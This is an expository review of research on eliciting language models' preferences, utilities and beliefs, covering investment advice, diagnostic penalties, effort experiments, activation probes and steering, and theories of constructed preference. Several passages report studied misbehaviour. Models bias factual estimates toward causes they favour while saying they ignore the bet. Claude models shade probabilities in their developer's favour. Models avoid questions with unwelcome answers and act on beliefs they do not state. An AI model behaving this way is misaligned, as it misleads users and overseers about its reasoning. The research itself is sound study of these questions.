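An adviser can ask users what they want, but their answers may be unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in investment advice, using a US survey in which 3,712 people said in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. They chose from four answers, ranging from none to substantial. The answers from the two years had a correlation of 0.47, and 41% of people changed theirs.

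The researchers then took 800 households from the survey and asked seven models what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They gave each model the same facts twice, once with the household's 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 answer. For households whose risk answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

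Some movement is reasonable, since a client who becomes more cautious should get more cautious advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, which treats each answer as a true attitude plus random noise. The reliability ρ is the share of the variance in answers that comes from true attitudes, and they estimated it with the correlation of 0.47. R² is the share that facts in the client's profile, such as age and wealth, can predict, which was 0.21. The weight on the answer is then

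λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

The facts account for 0.21 of the variance. The remaining 0.79 consists of 0.26 from true attitudes and 0.53 from noise, so on average only about a third of the gap between a client's answer and what the facts predict reflects her true attitude. If a client's age and wealth predict level 2 and she picks level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33.

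The models discounted the answers much less than this. Bakshi and colleagues added a note to some prompts saying that answers to the risk question were very reliable. Without the note, five of the models responded to the answer at least 96% as strongly as they did with the note. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%, whereas a model that discounted by λ would respond 33% as strongly. The researchers calculate that the recommendations moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they would have with proper discounting.

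The figure of 0.33 assumes that the noise is unrelated to the client's attitude and circumstances, and that every change between the two surveys is noise. The second assumption is doubtful, because the 2008 financial crisis happened between the surveys and some people may really have become more cautious. A separate retest over six months without a crisis gave a correlation of 0.57, which would raise λ to about 0.46. The comparison with the models' advice also assumes that the advice is linear in the answer, and that the note shows how a model would respond to a client's true attitude. If the reliability were 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice would be close to the benchmark, and the other six models' advice would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far.

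Discounting a client's answers also changes whose preference the advice follows, because it replaces part of what the client said with what people of similar age and wealth tend to say. When the researchers told the models that the answers were unreliable, the average recommendation for clients who said they wanted no risk rose from 4% stocks to 22%. That increase may help a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the wishes of one who did want no risk. Telling the models that they must act in the client's best interest barely changed how far the advice moved. The advice may already have reflected that duty, or the instruction may have been too general to affect how the models used the answers.

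A better solution is to ask the client. In a scripted test on 200 households, the client gave an answer one level away from their previous one, which moved the advice by 33.5 percentage points on average. When the adviser asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the advice ended up 1.9 points from where it would have been without the mistake. When the client confirmed the change, the advice moved slightly further than it had without the question. Real clients will be less clear than the scripted ones, but asking can correct mistakes without assuming that every unusual answer is one.

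### The same threshold from different beliefs

Advice about a risk depends on how likely the adviser thinks the harm is, as well as on how bad it would be. Suppose someone offers a user r dollars to accept a probability p of losing L dollars. An assistant that considers only the average outcome recommends accepting when r is greater than pL, so its threshold is

r = pL

A threshold of 10 dollars fits a 1% chance of losing 1,000 dollars and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 dollars equally well. When the harm is something like a drug's side effect, the researcher wants to know L, the sum that would offset it. One assistant may treat the side effect as fairly common and mild, and another as rare and terrible, yet both give the same advice at every price. If the prompt states that the probability p is 1%, the first assistant's threshold should stay at 10 dollars and the second's should rise to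 100. Risk aversion would add a third unknown, because a cautious assistant's threshold would be higher than pL.

Beliefs can also affect advice that doesn't seem to involve risk. Suppose an assistant values the user's hour at 10 dollars but assigns only a 50% probability to the office paying. Its threshold is then 10/0.5 = 20 dollars. In the experiments by Cedro and colleagues, the models that described offers of free money as suspicious may also have treated payment as uncertain. In the study of 193 countries, the name of a country could change the probability a model assigns to the refund arriving.

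### Inferring penalties from diagnoses

In their study of diagnoses, Yamin and colleagues addressed this problem by using each model's stated probability of disease to infer its penalties for errors and deferrals. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.4 for a deferral. If the probability of disease is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing the disease, 4p for ruling it out and 0.4 for deferring. A model minimizes its expected penalty by ruling the disease out when p is below 10%, diagnosing it when p is above 60%, and deferring in between.

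The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 on four diagnostic tasks. The table compares the penalties each model stated with those the researchers fitted to its decisions, and gives the percentage of decisions each set predicted. For the last column, they put the model's own probability estimate in the prompt and refitted the penalties.

| Model | Stated in general | Stated for the case | Fitted | Fitted, probability in prompt |
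|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

The fitted penalties predicted more decisions than the stated ones for all four models, although for Llama they were only slightly better than its stated penalties for the case. The comparison favours the fitted penalties because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Some decisions were also easy to predict, because in some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a deferral penalty near zero predicts that without any careful weighing of errors. Still, the stated penalties for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed to predict about three quarters of its decisions, so a user who relied on its stated priorities would often misjudge what it would do.

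The last column shows a problem for the whole approach. Giving a model its own probability estimate should change neither its beliefs nor its penalties, but the models deferred less, so the fitted penalty for deferring rose. A similar change occurred when the researchers supplied the true probability. They tried to predict how much this would reduce losses from errors, assuming that only the beliefs changed. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they also used new penalties, but they had fitted those penalties to the same decisions they were trying to explain.

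Stating the probability in the prompt only partly solves the r = pL problem. If the prompt says that the chance of a loss is 1%, the researcher knows p, but the statement may also change how the model weighs the loss. The resulting threshold then applies to prompts that state a probability, which most users won't provide.

### Whether stated probabilities match decisions

Working out penalties from stated probabilities makes sense only if the model acts on those probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this on the same models and the same kinds of diagnosis, without assuming anything about the penalties. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about whether a patient is ill, the model's decision should provide no further information. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of a disease and diagnoses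 half of them. If 40% of the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the others, the model acted on information that its stated probability left out.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama. Rounding could explain part of this improvement. A model that gives 30% for every patient whose risk is between 25% and 35% may still make different decisions for patients at the two ends of that range.

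The researchers also tested whether the decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama on the fever task. Passing both tests would show only that the decisions could have come from someone who held the stated beliefs. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass.

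Hidden information can distort the fitted penalties. If a model gives a 30% chance of disease but acts as though the chance were 60%, its willingness to diagnose will look like a strong aversion to missing cases. In the study of penalties, adding random noise to the stated probabilities hardly changed the results, but this error isn't random. Hidden information makes a model more likely to diagnose the patients whose stated probability is too low.

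Newer models seem to have more coherent beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The questions asked for a probability, a rating or a decision. They then estimated one number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

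Some questions described the same decision in three ways. To make a 20% probability the point at which a model should act, the prompt could state that threshold directly, say that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that won 4 points if the event occurred and lost 1 point otherwise. These descriptions are equivalent for someone who only wants the best average result. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the correct threshold under each one. The thresholds of weaker models varied with the description, and these models often required a higher probability to bet than to act under the other descriptions. This could be a framing effect or an aversion to risk. Either way, a researcher who assumed that these models maximised the average would infer the wrong L.

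It also matters when the model is asked for its belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability from one call may therefore not be the belief behind the advice in another. But asking for both in the same conversation can change the advice, as the medical decisions showed. Smolin and Wilder avoided both problems by saving each piece of reasoning and continuing it separately for each question, so the probability and the decision started from the same text and neither could influence the other. Predictions were usually better when the probability and the decision came from the same reasoning. For a threshold of 10 dollars, this approach would give a probability for each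 run of the advice. If the model was risk-neutral, dividing 10 by that probability would give an estimate of L.

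## Whether elicited utilities predict other behaviour

Researchers usually check a fitted utility by predicting answers held out of the fitting. If a utility fitted to 800 A-or-B questions also predicts the answers to another 200, it captures more than the noise in the first 800. But the new questions share the same wording, answer format and kinds of outcome, so any habit that shaped the first answers also shapes the new ones. For example, a program that always picks the alphabetically first description would score 100% on this check.

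Predicting behaviour on a different task is a harder test of elicited utilities, because habits tied to one question format are less likely to carry over. Suppose a model's A-or-B answers imply that it values clean rivers above new roads. If it also steers donors towards river charities, the utilities have predicted behaviour that the question format can't easily explain.

Elicited utilities can predict a model's choices without affecting how hard it works. A travel agent may rank hotels in the same order every day and recommend them accordingly without working harder for clients who book the best one. An advice threshold describes what a model recommends, so it could be informative even if the model's effort never varied. Effort matters more for the worry that a model might pursue its own goals, for example by doing worse work for causes it dislikes.

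### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when a good result would bring about something they prefer. They first asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes were numbers of people saved from different religions or countries, numbers of animals saved, and political policies. They used the fitting method from *Utility Engineering* to estimate a utility for each model in each of the four domains. The 28 utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. Some of these choices must have been easy, such as whether to save 1,000 people or 10.

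The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of seven models, four tasks and four domains, which made 8,400 pairs. Three language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the promised outcome, and the majority decided.

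The table shows how often, in per cent, the judges preferred the text written under the condition named first. It leaves out ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Urged to do well or not | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
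| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging the model to do well improved the text in 25. The preferred outcome's overall win rate was 51.2%, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the experiment could have missed an advantage of two or three points but probably not a large one. If utilities motivated the models, a wider gap between the two outcomes should also have produced more wins for the preferred one, but the slope of this relationship was 0.004, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.020. The models didn't write better texts to save 1,000 lives than they did in a competition with no stated outcome.

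Urging the models improved their writing, so they could evidently write better than they did by default. This counts against a simple version of the idea that rewards showed no effect because the models always do their best. Lack of time to think doesn't explain the null result either, because the essays showed it even when the models could reason first.

But a model might aim for whatever standard the user's request sets and regard the sponsor's plans as irrelevant. Naming a different charity doesn't change the request the way urging the model to do well does. A conscientious translator with strong political views would do the same. The sponsor's promise was also a weak incentive, because a better essay only raises the chance of winning against unknown rivals. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the elicited preferences don't act as incentives. Their evidence for this is good on these tasks,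 but it is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences.

The harmful outcomes complicate the null result. Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals before judging, and the remaining texts still lost about 60% of their comparisons. They chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to oppose them, but did not measure where each model ranked them. In three of the four domains of the main test, even a low-ranked outcome saved lives. Models may therefore make less effort for outcomes they find unacceptable while ignoring differences between acceptable ones.

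A ranking that doesn't affect effort can still affect advice. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured models' preferences between entities and tested whether they affected other behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the incentive experiment, reports that the models again valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe. Zhou and Ackerman argue that such preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems too reassuring for an assistant that recommends where to send aid, because the ranking could affect its recommendations without affecting its effort.

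### Choosing tasks and then doing them

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. In the experiment on tedium, a model chose between a batch of a task and a batch twice as large. Three of the tasks were mechanical, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same output length, the models generally chose the smaller batch more often for mechanical tasks than for creative ones, and this gap was larger in more capable models.

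Saving tokens can't explain the gap, since a creative text of the same length uses as many. But all three mechanical tasks have answers that can be wrong, and a longer list allows more mistakes, whereas a metaphor can't be marked incorrect. Models may therefore be avoiding mistakes rather than tedium. Asking for 80 bland sentences with no right answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

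Another experiment compared what models write freely with what they choose between two options. Wang and colleagues let the models write anything they liked, and 84% of the essays were contemplative in tone. They then worked backwards from such essays to 20 questions that would produce similar answers, and mixed these with 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the 20 new questions to every category of real ones. Held-out accuracy can't show this kind of agreement between tasks. However, a language model produced the new questions, and the models also preferred well-written questions in general, so writing quality could explain part of the effect.

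The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The estimated effect was −310 Elo points, which means that, all else being equal, a model would choose such a question over an ordinary one about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, but avoiding a question isn't the same as flattering the asker. Users also rarely let an assistant choose between questions.

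More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, in line with *Utility Engineering*. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the chance of a cycle was −0.67, and still −0.60 without the six most position-biased models. For professional tasks, the correlation without the most position-biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

These choices have consequences for the model, but the model still makes them by choosing A or B on the first line of its response. For the professional tasks, the researchers stopped each response after 300 tokens to save money, though the models had no way of knowing this when they chose. The experiments measured which tasks the models chose, not how well they did the ones they disliked.

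### Estimates that favour a good cause

Preferences can also influence a model's answers to factual questions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, the user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without a bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would send money to the good cause half the time.

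The bias is 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so around 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias among the frontier models, at 0.16, or 58% of estimates. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million spots. As it reasoned, its estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while it repeatedly stated that it was ignoring the bet.

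Two differences between the situations could explain the apparent conflict with the null result on writing quality. A small change to a giraffe's spots decides where the money goes, whereas a better essay might change nothing. The choice in the bet is also between a good cause and a bad one, which is a much starker contrast than between two groups of people whose lives a sponsor might save.

It is less clear whose values bias the estimates, because some of the bias may come from the models trying to please the user, despite the explicit request for accuracy. The bias was also at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked. Claude models also biased their estimates so that the user, rather than the friend, could pick the charity, though this bias was smaller. Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values from the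 same estimates that those values are meant to explain, so the bet doesn't test a utility measured elsewhere. They don't claim that the models pursue these values in other contexts.

Their test with leisure activities does compare two tasks. They asked models how much they liked various activities and, in a separate conversation, asked them to pick randomly between two activities for an undecided user. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated higher. The bias persisted even when a model could use a clock to generate a random choice. Stated preferences therefore predicted behaviour in a task they should not have influenced.

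In an exploratory experiment, models also worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is the most direct evidence against Zhou and Ackerman's null result. The effect may have appeared because a completed transfer delivers the preferred outcome immediately. Because the experiment was exploratory, its finding needs replication before it can outweigh 8,400 judged pairs, but it is a reason not to extend the null result to every kind of task.

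Bias in a model's stated probabilities also distorts the values researchers infer from them. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models gave a lower probability of the AI bubble popping when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than in another AI company. In the earlier example of a 10-dollar threshold for accepting a risk, a 1% chance of harm implied a harm of 1,000 dollars. If the model favours acceptance and states a chance of 0.5% instead, the researcher will calculate 2,000 dollars. Researchers ask about probability separately to keep the model's beliefs out of the inferred value, but here the model's preference would bias the answer and double the estimated harm.

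### Preferences in games and in questionnaires

A utility can include several goals that conflict, such as earning money, helping a partner and protecting the environment. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated the weights on such goals in two ways and compared them. One set of weights came from 15 choice instruments, ten of them established in research on people, in which a model divides money or chooses between fixed allocations. The other came from three games played with a scripted partner for up to five rounds. In both cases, the utility of an outcome, apart from a constant scale, was

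U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE

where X is the model's own payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. Altruism, θₐ, is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. The weights on money, inequality and the environment add up to one in absolute size.

In the public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each token the model contributes returns 0.4 to it, a net loss of 0.6, and gives 0.8 to its partner. A model whose utility depends only on money, with a weight of 0.5 on each player's payoff, gains −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 in utility per token and so contributes all 10. If the model instead put no weight on its partner's payoff, it would lose 0.6 per token and contribute nothing.

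Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Without a persona, all three had an altruism of about one half in the choice instruments and close to zero in every game. Their environmental weights were also high in the instruments and much lower in the games. A low contribution can come from poor planning as well as selfishness, so the researchers estimated how far ahead each model planned, how often it repeated its last move and how random its choices were. They also looked at final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan. The utilities from the instruments still predicted that each model would earn less than it did in every game.

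Yamin and colleagues found a comparable gap in diagnoses, where stated penalties predicted fewer decisions than fitted ones. In the games, though, part of the gap may arise because the prompts describe tokens, rounds and an opponent, so the models may treat the games as contests to earn more. The environmental weights are also hard to compare, because some instruments involved real causes and emission permits while the games used abstract environmental units. The altruism weights don't have this problem, since they compare one player's money with the other's.

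Agreement between games was better. Abels and colleagues gave the language models 23 personas with different priorities, fitted the full model to one game and used it unchanged in another. The fitted model predicted choices about as accurately as a perfect planner that followed the persona's instructions, and often more accurately. This is better evidence than predicting held-out questions from the same game, because the rules and incentives differ. But all three games used tokens and a scripted partner with a disclosed strategy, and each had only one wording, so the shared format could still explain some of the agreement. The transferred model also included the estimated planning and randomness, so its accuracy can't be attributed to the utility alone. Priorities also changed between games for one persona, which was told to care only about the environment. Its average environmental weight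 was 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss and 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Do LLMs Want?* with other open-weight models, mostly between 7 and 27 billion parameters. In the dictator game, where a player divides a sum with someone who has no say, most models chose a nearly equal split. The researchers attributed this to a stronger aversion to inequality than people usually show. In a simple version of this explanation, a player's utility is their own payoff minus β times the amount by which it exceeds the other's. Giving away a dollar costs the player a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so a player with β above 0.5 gives until the shares are equal.

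The models' fairness depended on how the decision was described. When Cook and colleagues presented it as a currency exchange, the models moved towards keeping more for themselves. That shift is reasonable if the new description no longer makes clear that another person gets the rest, because the outcome is then different. Changing from first-person to third-person wording also produced systematic differences, which are harder to defend. The strong inequality aversion Cook and colleagues found also conflicts with the near-zero inequality weights in the later study by Abels and colleagues. A player who weighs both payoffs equally and doesn't mind inequality is indifferent between all divisions of a fixed sum, so the later estimates wouldn't predict a preference for equal splits. The two studies used different models and methods, and either difference could explain the conflict.

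Cook and colleagues also had models search for a job by accepting or rejecting wage offers one at a time. The lowest wage a model accepts is a threshold, and it shows how patient the model is if the model understands the problem. Suppose a worker can take a permanent job at $600 a week or wait one unpaid week for a certain offer of $660. If she values a dollar next week at δ dollars now, waiting is worth δ × 660/600 times as much as accepting, so she is indifferent when δ is about 0.91. The models' job-search decisions were less consistent with any single utility than their divisions of money, and the preferences they implied were more fragile. A threshold may therefore be easy to interpret in a one-off decision but misleading when the model has to look ahead.

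### Evidence from inside the models

Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to predict utilities from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it updates layer by layer. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, if an assistant advises waiting regardless of the size of a payment, a probe could probably still recover that size from the assistant's activations.

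Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour by steering the model. They choose a direction v, a list of numbers as long as the activations h, and replace h with h + av while the model runs, where a sets the strength. If adding v changes the model's choices and adding random directions of the same size does not, v can influence those choices.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports correlational and causal evidence for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to its choices and trained a probe to predict those utilities. The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for tasks outside the training set and at 0.83 for topics left out of training. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations for one task and subtracting it from those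 for the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. Random directions had no effect.

The probe was even more accurate for Qwen 3.5 122B, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering did not produce a similar swing. The direction might not affect Qwen's choices, or the method might not suit its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Even in Gemma, preferences across personas and topics were easiest to read at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show where, or whether, a model uses the information.

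Several other attempts to steer choices had smaller effects. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along a direction that encoded the incentive in a game shifted choices only weakly, and mainly where the incentive alone determined the preferred action. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) steered a model's decisions along a direction from pain to pleasure, which had almost no effect at low strength and a modest effect at high strength. Steering along a direction aimed at the answer scores produced large changes, so the experiment could have detected a strong effect. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) shifted choices between immediate and long-term rewards more successfully, but doesn't claim to have found the full mechanism behind them.

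Gemma's preference direction has a large effect on choices, but it may represent something closer to approval or agreement than to the value of an outcome. It also separated true statements from false ones, and steering along it could override refusals. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes a single axis that influences judgements of value, sentiment and truth.

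Suppose steering raises the lowest payment for which an assistant advises waiting an hour from 20 dollars to 25. Steering may have made the hour seem more costly or made the assistant less inclined to say Yes to anything. A researcher could test this by repeating the experiment with a two-hour wait. If each hour now costs 5 dollars more, the two-hour threshold should rise by 10 dollars. A general reluctance to say Yes would raise both thresholds by about the same amount, provided that the probability of a Yes rises with payment at the same rate for both waits.

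Even a successful intervention doesn't show that a model has a single utility, because the direction's ratings can change with the persona. When Gemma played an evil character, the probe's ratings of the same pairs of tasks reversed, with harmful tasks scoring higher than benign ones. A probe trained on a separate model's representation of the same text still rated the benign tasks higher, which suggests that Gemma's direction tracks what the current character prefers. Steering along this direction also controlled the choices of all six personas tested, moving the chance of a given choice from about 5% to 95% on average. The personas thus share part of a mechanism for evaluating tasks but use it to produce different rankings. This sharing has limits, since probes barely transferred between the default assistant and a version of Qwen that had been made sadistic by further training.

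The researchers claim only that such a direction exists, and they found several independent directions that predict Gemma's preferences. Work on broader values also suggests that a model can reach a choice through more than one mechanism. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts separate directions for values that a model expresses by default and values that a prompt tells it to express. Directions extracted from English text also worked in other languages with only a moderate loss of effectiveness, so they aren't tied to particular words. This makes them more useful for predicting behaviour under a new wording, but having directions for "security" and "benevolence" isn't enough to predict how much of one a model would give up for the other.

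To connect these directions with a stable utility, a researcher would have to predict the size of steering's effect in more than one task. For example, if steering raises the value of an hour from 20 to 30 dollars in Yes-or-No advice, it should also raise the minimum payment the assistant names for an hour by about 10 dollars, and make the assistant choose a queue that is an hour shorter over a saving of 25 dollars. If only the Yes-or-No advice changed, the direction would control that advice without representing a value the model uses elsewhere.

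## Noisy, constructed and context-dependent preferences

Suppose an assistant's threshold for an hour's paid wait is 15 dollars under one wording, 20 under another and 40 under a third. All three wordings describe the same offer, and each threshold stays the same when the question is repeated. The assistant might have one value for the hour that some of the wordings distort, or no value until it has to answer. It might also care about something in the wordings that the researcher considers irrelevant, or be playing a character whose values are not its own.

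### Four accounts of an unstable threshold

On the fixed-utility account, the three thresholds are imperfect readings of a single value. Tversky and Thaler compared values on this view to body temperature, which people report as best they can, possibly with bias. Mazeika and colleagues' method fits this account because it treats contradictory answers as random variation around fixed averages. Buchanan and Foster are more cautious and interpret answers this way only if the answers meet certain conditions, such as an option's utility not depending on its letter label.

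In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that when options are important, complex or unfamiliar, people build a preference on the spot rather than look it up on a "master list". They might adjust a convenient number or follow the attribute that seems most important. In one experiment he describes, people comparing cleaner air with a better computer tended to choose the air, perhaps because there are nobler reasons for wanting it, but to put a higher price on the computer, which comes with familiar prices. On this construction account, the assistant has no value for an hour's wait until a prompt supplies reasons and numbers to build one from.

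On the context account, the assistant's preferences are stable, but context is part of what they are about. If one prompt mentions an hour's "wait" and another an hour of "sitting around", the assistant may treat these as different outcomes, worth 20 and 40 dollars to avoid. Its choices then seem inconsistent only if a researcher counts the two as the same.

According to the character account, models produce text by simulating personas, and the preferences in the text belong to the persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* adopts this view and treats the helpful assistant as the default persona after training. The 20 dollars would then be this character's advice, and a different character might advise something else.

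The accounts differ in what they predict when a researcher changes only the wording, only the format or only the role.

| Account | New wording | New format | New role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility | Random shifts, or a bias that recurs in other questions | A distortion that one can estimate and remove | Same utility, perhaps with a new bias |
| Construction | Shifts when the wording suggests different reasons, mostly for unfamiliar choices | Systematic differences, with no format giving the true value | Shifts when the role suggests different reasons |
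| Context | Shifts only if the wording changes something the model cares about | The same | The same |
| Character | Little change unless the wording suggests another character | Little change | A new set of preferences, stable within the role |

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. This change falls between a change of wording and a change of role. In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of these five conditions. They found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5%.

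In a second experiment, they fitted utilities to choices between 50 outcomes. When the task changed, the order of the categories of outcome stayed broadly the same, but the order within a category often didn't. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Paraphrasing the prompt or changing the temperature had much smaller effects.

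Random error can't explain these results, because the models all shifted in the same direction. Relative to its own average, every model favoured countries in the Global South more when writing the video blog, and countries in the Global North more when it had no writing task. Asking the question without a writing task gave results near one end of the range, which is a reason to doubt that it reveals a model's true values.

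The other three accounts can all explain the shifts. A video blog task may elicit different reasons, as the construction account predicts. It also changes what the model is choosing, because the best country to mention to an audience may not be the one it would rank highest without an audience. Trhlik and colleagues distinguish their writing tasks from personas because the tasks don't tell the model to be someone else. But in the script, the model speaks in the first person as the user, which is close to playing a character. Asking for the same script in the third person would help separate these effects.

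### Removing the errors

One can try to defend the idea of a fixed utility by treating deviations from it as mistakes and removing them, as many behavioural economists do with people's choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach assumes the fixed utility exists when it should prove that it does.

In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. We have the same problem with the thresholds of $15, $20 and $40.

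Preference purification is meant to solve this problem by working out what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine him with perfect powers of reasoning and call him SuperReasoner. He knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit, but this knowledge may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is at the front without making an error in reasoning, so removing Joe's errors would not stop his choice from depending on the counter.

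We can get a single answer only by assuming that Joe contains an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Infante and colleagues point out that nobody has explained, in psychological terms, how such an agent would form its preferences.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made an error, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. An adviser's threshold can be wrong similarly. If a user has said that she would gladly wait an hour for 18 dollars, advising her to refuse 35 dollars for the same wait is a mistake. But the standard is the user's preference, so correcting the advice gives no evidence about a hidden utility in the assistant.

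Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, divides the critique into three claims: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose, instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. He questions all three. Infante and colleagues answer in *‘On the Econ within’: a reply to Daniel Hausman* that his defence still relies on an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not the reasoning that led to them. Purification could then mean making the attitudes coherent, without assuming that the person already had a coherent agent inside.

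This removes the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't determine the thresholds. Setting all three to 15 dollars or all three to 40 would make the assistant coherent. Choosing between these options requires a further rule, such as changing as few answers as possible.

Infante and colleagues accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. If a model of unemployment requires every job seeker to have one home, an economist may assign one to people who have two or none, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Averaging the three thresholds to get 25 dollars is also regularisation, and may be convenient for software that needs a single number.

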